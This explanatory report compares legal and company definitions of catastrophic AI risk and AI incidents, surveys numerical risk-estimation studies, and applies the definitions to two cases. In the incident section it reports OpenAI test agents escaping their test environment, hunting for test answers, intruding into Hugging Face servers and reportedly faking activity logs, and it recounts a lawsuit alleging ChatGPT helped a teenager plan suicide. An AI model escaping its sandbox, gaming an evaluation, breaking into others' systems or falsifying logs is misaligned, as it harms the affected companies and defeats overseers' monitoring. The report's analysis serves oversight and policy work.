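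New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally used the term "critical harm" for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. A law firm's summary, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), explains that Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that replaced this term and definition with California's. The change lowered the casualty threshold by about half, so more risks now meet it, but the amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a requirement for yearly audits. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

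Illinois adopted nearly the same definition in July 2026. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version that passed the bill's first chamber) has the same numbers, kinds of conduct and exclusions. The main difference is that the Illinois act would require large developers to get an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor would check whether the company had met the law's requirements for its framework and reports, so an audit would not settle whether the company's thresholds were appropriate.

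Because three large states use the same definition, a developer can assess its models once for all of them. But Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" separately from risk in general, and the Act sets no casualty figure for the most capable models. The definition has three main parts. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

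The EU's definition can include harm that no single incident would reveal. Suppose a thousand recruitment firms build hiring tools on one general-purpose model that slightly underrates applicants from a minority. No tool does much damage alone, but a regulator could argue that the bias affects fundamental rights and spreads from one model to a thousand products. California's definition plainly excludes this case. The EU also uses a lower compute threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

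The disadvantage is vagueness, because "significant" has no number attached and almost any widely used technology affects "society as a whole". The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to make the duties more concrete. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply. Signatories always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to rights and to society.

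The first three overlap heavily with California's list, and only manipulation is clearly additional. OpenAI's framework covers the same four categories, has none for discrimination, and cites California's 50 deaths and $1 billion as examples of systemic risk. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the first three, but its work on manipulation is still at an early stage. It has not set firm levels for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. As written, the EU's definition is much broader than California's, but OpenAI, one of the largest developers, has so far applied it as something close to California's list plus manipulation.

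### How the thresholds sort systems A and B

| Definition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe harm | No | Not quite, unless indirect losses are large |
| OpenAI: Critical level in cybersecurity | No | Probably |
| Anthropic: catastrophic risk | No | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind: expected harm "at severe scale" | No | Depends on the reading |
| California, New York and Illinois: catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material" |
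| EU: systemic risk | No | Probably |

System B's attack destroys $100 billion of property, while the phrase "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition suggests at least twice that. Lost production while companies rebuilt could make up the difference, since OpenAI counts all economic damage. But a model that can carry out such an attack on well-defended targets without human guidance would probably be at the Critical level anyway, because that level depends on what the model can do. The level would be the same if the annual chance of an attack were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000.

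Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A loss equal to about a thousandth of the world's annual output would hardly destabilise global systems, unless the attack disabled something like the banking network. Google DeepMind's phrase, which was written for manipulation, is ambiguous when applied to system B. System B easily qualifies if "severe" describes the attack, but if it describes the *expected* harm, the figure is $10 million a year, the same as for system A.

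The state definition fits system B best, because the attack is a single incident without human oversight and causes 100 times the required damage. If a human criminal supervised the same attack, it would no longer match the second kind of conduct on the list.

System A meets none of the thresholds, and its small losses are only one reason. If it wrongly rejected every applicant for a year, the loss would be $10 billion, ten times California's figure. But lost earnings are probably not property damage, rejecting applicants isn't on the list of conduct, and a simple hiring tool isn't a frontier model. The EU also wouldn't call the risk systemic, though it would still list the tool as high-risk because of its purpose.

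### Whether to draw a line at all

The best argument for a threshold is that it keeps companies from neglecting rare dangers while they deal with frequent ones. A company that ranked risks by the number of complaints would spend its time on wrong answers and rude replies, which people complain about every day, and not on preventing a pandemic, which would draw no complaints until it started. OpenAI gives a version of this argument for its high threshold. Putting the rare dangers on a separate list with its own staff and tests makes it harder for managers to keep postponing work on them.

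A threshold also limits the burden of regulation. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the $500 million revenue test exempts nearly all of them from the heavier duties. The legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need another law.

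Clarity is a weaker argument for a threshold of more than 50 deaths than it first appears. Anyone can check the death toll after a disaster, but the duties apply beforehand, when a developer has to judge whether the risk is foreseeable and material, and the threshold doesn't make that judgment easier.

A threshold also creates odd incentives around the cutoff. A safeguard that reduced the worst plausible outcome from 60 deaths to 45 would take a risk out of the legal definition, while one that reduced it from 5,000 deaths to 4,500 would not, even though it would save far more people.

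The more common objection is that thresholds exclude dispersed harm. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 deaths in 1,000 separate incidents, the total would be about 20 times California's figure, but no single incident would come close to it. A transport law with the same definition would cover airliner crashes but almost no road deaths. Supporters can answer that other laws deal with smaller harms, and Anthropic and OpenAI both point to other company policies that do so. This answer works fairly well for system A, because discrimination law already applies to hiring, at least when the errors fall mainly on one group. It is much less convincing for harms that are both new and dispersed, such as manipulation by chatbots, which older laws may not cover.

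The lack of a probability is a problem even for someone who cares only about catastrophes. Thresholds cover rare events, and the probability of a rare event is both the hardest thing to know about it and what matters most in deciding how much to spend on prevention. Two developers could publish equally thorough frameworks, pass the same audit and apply the same capability levels, even if one privately put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in a million.

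## Attempts to estimate AI risk in numbers (from 2024)

Anyone who defines risk as probability times severity has to put a number on both, whereas capability levels leave out probability. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power calculate the probability of disasters that have rarely or never happened. Since 2024, researchers have tried to do the same for advanced AI, but critics argue that some of the figures are too unreliable to use.

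### Splitting a disaster into steps

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as two connected tasks. An analyst builds scenarios, each a chain of events leading from a hazard to a harm, and then estimates how likely and how damaging each scenario is. This is close to Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. A good scenario includes the event that starts the chain, the conditions it needs, and the points at which a safeguard or a person could stop it.

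Engineers often draw scenarios as trees. An event tree starts with one event and works forwards. In an example from the paper, a company releases a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes. The branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the criminals get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers use the smallest of these combinations to find where a system is most vulnerable.

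The 1 in 10,000 annual chance of system B's $100 billion cyberattack could come from a chain like this one, in which every figure is invented:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| During the year, the model attempts an attack that nobody asked for | 1 in 5 |
| The developer's safeguards fail to stop the attempt | 1 in 10 |
| The model breaks into software that thousands of companies use | 1 in 20 |
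| The companies fail to contain the attack before it destroys $100 billion of property | 1 in 10 |

1/5 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Suppose new tests show that the safeguards fail only 1 time in 100. The annual probability falls to 1 in 100,000, and the expected loss falls from $10 million to $1 million. If the safeguards instead fail every time, the probability rises to 1 in 1,000 and the expected loss to $100 million. Because the steps multiply, a tenfold error in one of them produces a tenfold error in the result, even if the analysts know the other three exactly.

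In practice, every step is uncertain. Analysts can deal with this by running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each step from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process thousands of times. Suppose the analysts are 90% sure that each figure in the table is within a factor of three of the truth. If their errors are unrelated, high and low guesses partly cancel out, and 90% of the simulated results fall between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 1,100. If the same optimism or pessimism affects all four guesses, the range widens to between 1 in 810,000 and about 1 in 120. (These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

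Even when the errors are unrelated, the average simulated probability is about 2.4 in 10,000, higher than the original answer, because a result nine times too high raises the average far more than a result nine times too low reduces it. The expected loss therefore rises from $10 million to $24 million a year, even though the best guesses are the same.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each probability takes account of the steps before it. Touzet and colleagues say that published estimates tend to overlook this. Experts asked how often system B could break into widely used software may answer for a typical model, but a model that has just got past its safeguards is probably more skilled. If such a model would succeed half the time instead of 1 time in 20, the annual probability rises to 1 in 1,000. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem, because an attacker learns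 from earlier failures. One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on the others, so that analysts can update the whole network when they learn something about one part of it.

### Where the probabilities come from

Because there are few past incidents to count, analysts mostly ask experts for estimates. In one 2025 study that Touzet and colleagues describe, Murray showed cybersecurity specialists increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with a model that capable would be to complete a particular step of an attack. This turns a test score into a probability that can be used in a risk model, but the conversion depends entirely on the specialists' judgement.

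Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. They recommend a ladder of methods that Paté-Cornell set out in 1996. On its lowest rungs, analysts only identify a hazard or describe the worst case. Higher up, they give a single best estimate, then a full risk curve, and at the top a family of curves that shows how unsure they are. Capability levels belong near the bottom.

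Touzet and colleagues argue for numbers mostly on practical grounds. Numbers help analysts identify which step AI makes much more likely, and therefore where a new safeguard would do most good. Analysts can also check them against later incidents. Touzet and colleagues don't claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. In the chain for system B, for example, "1 in 10,000" looks like a measurement even when all four numbers used to calculate it are invented.

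They also distinguish risk models from "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases. A developer writing one looks for enough evidence to support a conclusion, and may never examine the scenarios that would undermine it. A risk model can supply part of the evidence for a safety case, but a safety case can be convincing even if no one has worked through how the system could fail.

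### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

To act on a risk estimate, a regulator also needs a limit on how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how older industries have set such limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

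Nobody could test an aircraft against that limit directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is well within the limit. A flaw shared by both systems would invalidate the calculation. Software is especially likely to have such flaws, and aviation regulators generally don't ask for its failure probability. They require stricter development and testing where a fault would be more dangerous.

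Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of calculated probabilities and fixed requirements in all five industries they examined, which also included finance and submarines. They think AI needs both, but the fixed requirements are hard to apply to it. Developers train a large model instead of designing its internal logic, so there is no blueprint an inspector could use to verify that it will never do a particular thing.

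British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, an operator has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

System B's annual chance of 1 in 10,000 would equal the upper limit in the nuclear figures. That is about 1 in 88 million per hour, or 11 times the aviation limit. Neither comparison is exact, because the nuclear limit concerns a person's death and the aviation limit concerns the loss of an aircraft, whereas system B destroys property. Neither limit applies to system A, because nobody dies when the tool wrongly rejects an application. A regulator would have to decide which harm a limit applies to before borrowing it from another industry.

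### A proposal for AI, and what became of it

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (now usually called GovAI) suggested that AI companies and regulators set limits of the same kind. For example, a limit might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

A company could use such a limit directly, by estimating a model's risk before release and adding safeguards until the estimate met the limit. Koessler and colleagues thought the estimates were too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommended that companies define limits on risk, use these to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

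System B's chain shows how this might work. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of a $100 billion attack. With the other three steps unchanged, the model's chance of breaking into widely used software has to be at most 1 in 200. The company would look for the test score at which experts put that chance at 1 in 200, and require stronger safeguards for any model that scored higher. The regulator would then have a reason for the threshold that others could dispute, although an error in the other steps would also make the threshold too high or too low.

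Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit first. A company that has already spent a lot of money on a model will be tempted to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and a limit written in advance makes this harder. The company also remains free to replace a safeguard with a better one, since the limit specifies a result, not a method. But the limit creates a new temptation to produce a low estimate of the risk. Gasiola and colleagues later called the same danger under the EU AI Act "risk hacking". Somebody also still has to decide how much risk a model's benefits justify, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to do so.

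Little of this has been adopted. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, but they could define these thresholds by capability instead of estimated risk. Neither the companies' capability thresholds nor the state laws on catastrophic risk set a numerical limit on the probability of harm. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 does call on companies to model systemic risks. But in December 2025, Touzet and colleagues still described comparing companies' estimates with regulators' limits as one possible arrangement for the future, and left policymakers to set those limits.

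### A running estimate with a budget

The risk from an AI system can also change after its release, as its users, data and software change. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitoring system that would keep estimating the risk while the AI is in use and intervene when the estimate got too high. They define AI risk, R, as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified period. This is expected loss, so systems A and B have the same R, $10 million a year.

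Banerjee and Raju divide R among a system's data, hardware and model, and give each component a risk budget, the most it may contribute. Suppose system A has a total budget of $12 million a year, with $4 million for each component, and that $8 million of its losses come from biased training data and $2 million from the model. The total is within budget but the data component is not, so the operator has to deal with the data. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the division is only a working approximation, because components interact.

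They also acknowledge that nobody can observe R, the harms or the probabilities directly. The monitor would track an AI system's inputs and outputs, predict the next exchange, and use any mismatch as evidence about the hidden state of each component. In their example, an assistant for doctors confidently answers a question about combining two medicines without citing a source. The monitor had given such an answer only a 4% chance. It rates the data component at 0.977, against a limit of 0.3, and the other two components well below their limits of 0.2. It then disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

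The ratings in this example are probabilities, not amounts of harm. A rating of 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, and would be the same whether the bad data threatened one patient or a million. Banerjee and Raju prove that keeping the ratings low also keeps the real risk within budget, but their theorems assume, among other things, that someone has calibrated the ratings against real risk and that the available interventions work. They chose the numbers in the example for illustration and have not tested the monitor on large AI systems or benchmark data. *CENTRY* therefore explains in detail how to manage an expected loss that someone already knows how to estimate, but no one knows how to estimate it for system B. If the model behaved normally until the day of the attack, the monitor would have had nothing unusual to detect.

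### Asking 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts for the probabilities directly. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They answered from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

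The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities, over the five years to 2030. Experts estimated severity only for the subjects they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy across a civilisation. Each expert did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI, while in "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

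These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
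| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and three of the risks in the table. All 24 were still at 5% or more.

Adding these chances together would be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% with independent risks, but 10% if the same event would count as a catastrophe in all 18 categories. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and they think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

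A different problem with the average severity scores is that systems with equal expected losses can get very different scores. System A would lose about $50 million over five years, which falls in the "substantial" band, so it would score 3. System B has the same expected loss, but it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a catastrophe over that period and otherwise does nothing, so it would score 1.002. The scores differ because a catastrophe scores only two points more than substantial damage, even though it is at least a thousand times as damaging. The chances of catastrophe are more informative than the averages for anyone mainly worried about extreme events.

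It is also unclear what the experts counted as a "catastrophe". American government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss. The study puts both in the same category, and Saeri and colleagues admit that their examples of each level may not be equivalent. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot study showed that some risks already caused more damage than that every year. An expert who added up losses over the whole five years would count $20 billion a year of AI-assisted fraud as a catastrophe, even without any single disaster.

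Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 much lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were considering far larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. The gap therefore doesn't show that either group is wrong. The Delphi figures may still be too high for other reasons. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and each participant rated the dangers they work on. Saeri and colleagues, who describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did.

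MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. That is about 2% a year, or roughly 200 times the upper British nuclear limit. But a nuclear operator must derive its figure from a model of the plant that inspectors can examine. The Delphi experts gave reasons for their answers, but they may have imagined different routes to a catastrophe. Their estimates can't yet replace such models for AI, but they are high enough to be a good reason to build them.

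### What the severity scale left out

One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which some researchers take seriously in case such systems can suffer. The experts had no proper way to rate it, because the scale covered ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but not harm to an AI. Participants were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Many found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of how important the risk was.

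Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores to mean that the risk is unimportant. The statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe still seems to include this risk, although it is unclear what a catastrophe would mean on a scale that doesn't count the victim. There was no column for animals either. A survey can only measure the severity of harms that its definition of harm includes, and more experts or more rounds would not have changed that.

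The choice of categories also had a milder effect on the results. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when participants named the three risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that participants may have been weighing concerns that the scale didn't fully capture, or that well-publicised dangers outside their own field came to mind more easily.

### Whether governments should use probabilities of extinction

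Extinction is the hardest AI risk to estimate in numbers. In July 2024, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an extinction probability doesn't provide any.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to arrive at a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers can do this for an asteroid whose orbit they know, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a guess expressed as a number. Knight drew much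 the same distinctions in 1921.

Supporters of forecasting reply that some people's judgements are demonstrably better than others'. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a good record on ordinary questions is no evidence of skill with very rare events. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens gets a penalty of 0.09. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster puts it at 1 in 100, the event almost certainly won't happen, and the penalty will be 0.0001. That is too small to notice among the penalties for ordinary questions, even though the estimate was wrong by a factor of 100.

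Forecasters also disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones.

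The usual reply is that people who make decisions without numbers still assume some. Koessler and colleagues had made a similar point about companies, which accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. Suppose a safeguard costing $50 million a year would prevent system B's $100 billion attack. The safeguard would pay for itself if the annual chance of the attack were more than 1 in 2,000. An official who rejects it after comparing only costs and losses has in effect judged the chance to be lower than that. Refusing to discuss probabilities would make this judgement harder to criticise.

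The reply is correct but proves less than its supporters sometimes want. The official only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 1 in 2,000, which is much easier than estimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice also works well for cheap measures. A safeguard that cost $50,000 a year would be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack were 1 in a million, so nobody would need to argue about the exact figure. The advice is less helpful for expensive measures, because few of them are worthwhile if the danger is negligible.

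If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries, extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. A pause in AI development that cost $1 trillion and removed the danger of extinction completely would then be worth the cost at any probability above 1 in 8,000. The median estimates of the tournament's experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.4%) are both above that threshold. If the pause reduced the danger by only a hundredth, the probability would have to be above 1.25%, so the experts' estimate would favour the pause and the superforecasters' would not. The decision therefore depends as much on how far a pause would reduce the danger as on the probability of extinction, and the tournament's medians are estimates only of the probability.

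## Two kinds of AI incident tested against the definitions (2025 and 2026)

Estimates of rare disasters are hard to check, but we can test the definitions on two events that have already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, but injured nobody. In April 2025, a sixteen-year-old ChatGPT user died, and his parents blame the chatbot. The intrusion resembles system B's cyberattack on a smaller scale. The death, like each of system A's wrongful rejections, involves one identifiable person.

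### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with weaker safeguards than on its public products. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and searched for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

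The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network and of a customer's application running at another firm, Modal. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe the monetary harm as limited and note that no one was physically injured.

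Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour separately, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they looked at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation.

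### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide that April. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing the family. The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn users of the danger.

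OpenAI published a blog post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve. It said its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its answer to the court that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

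In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the case with about a dozen similar ones and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). By July there were about two dozen cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026)), and the litigation could last for years. The court was still planning how to proceed, so ChatGPT's part in Adam's death remains an allegation.

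### Three official definitions

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines a **serious incident** as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- somebody's death, or serious damage to their health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
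- a breach of duties in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

California's SB 53 uses the term **critical safety incident**. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or steals them, without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
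2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

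*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2024, defines an **AI incident** as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An **AI hazard** is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident.

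Engineers use "hazard" for a source of harm, such as a design flaw. The OECD also uses the word for events, such as an agent's escape from a test. The OECD has a separate category for serious incidents, so the harm in an ordinary AI incident can be minor.

### Whether the intrusion counts

Whether the intrusion must be reported in the EU depends partly on whether the law covers a model that was never for sale. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the intrusion probably does not have to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

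The text strongly supports Küsters on the research model, because Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear. Its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset, and if the model was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties as its provider.

Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real-world conditions", but the agents' escape onto the internet probably didn't turn OpenAI's evaluation into that kind of test. Article 3(57) defines it as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a simulation.

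Even if the Act applies, one of the four listed harms must have occurred. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. It is hard to say whether the damage to Hugging Face's property was "serious", and DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. A breach of rights doesn't have to be serious, so the intrusion might qualify on that ground if the private data included personal data.

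The Commission hasn't ruled on whether the intrusion was a serious incident. On 23 July a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of it (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). The Commission's AI Office later found the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

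At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the first three kinds of critical safety incident. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, but nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth kind is harder to rule out, because it requires no injury or damage. When Arnold and Llerena examined it in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that METR later found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI was testing whether its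 models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company.

That leaves the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They thought an intrusion with limited damage was far from mass injury. OpenAI, however, called the event a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions nobody directed. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain which part of the fourth definition the intrusion failed to meet.

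Unlike the EU's rules, California's plainly cover unreleased models, and a company must state in its report whether the incident involved internal use. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their officials would face the same question about deception. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

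The OECD's definitions are easier to apply. Hugging Face lost control of servers and had to contain the intrusion, which is probably enough harm to property for the event to count as an AI incident. *Incident 1604* in the AI Incident Database, an independent catalogue, lists both Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed. Someone who doubts that a break-in damages property would still have to call the event an AI hazard, since it could plausibly have led to much worse harm.

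### Whether one death counts

A single death is enough to count as a serious incident under the EU's definition, and the word "indirectly" means ChatGPT need not have been the only cause. The definition doesn't specify how strong the evidence of a causal link must be. Under the draft guidance on high-risk systems that the European Commission (2025) published in September, the reporting deadlines start when a provider establishes a causal link or sees a reasonable likelihood of one (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A company therefore couldn't wait for a court's verdict before reporting.

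But the draft doesn't cover the separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and a general chatbot isn't on the high-risk list. The duty for general-purpose models began in August 2025, four months after Adam's death, and he lived in California. His death could therefore fit the EU's definition of a serious incident without OpenAI having had to report it there.

In California, one death or injury is also enough for the third kind of critical safety incident, but it must involve "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define. A chatbot that gives a user harmful replies hasn't obviously escaped anyone's control. The Raines' claim of defective design suggests instead that the product was dangerous as OpenAI built it. SB 53 also took effect only in January 2026 and covers only models above its computing threshold. Its catastrophe threshold applies to a single incident,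 so the deaths in separate lawsuits can't simply be added up to reach it.

Under the OECD's definition, Adam's death is a serious AI incident if the use of ChatGPT led to it, even indirectly. If a court finds that ChatGPT's use did not lead to his death, the conversations could still be an AI hazard, provided they could plausibly have led to such harm. The EU's and California's definitions have no similar category for a dangerous conversation that harmed nobody.

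In the table below, an asterisk marks the only answer that an authority has confirmed. The others are interpretations of the texts.

| Definition | Hugging Face intrusion | Adam Raine's death |
|---|---|---|
| EU: serious incident | Unclear, because of the research exemption and the word "serious" | Yes, if ChatGPT contributed |
| California: critical safety incident | No* | Probably not, even under today's law |
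| California: harm on a catastrophic scale | No | No |
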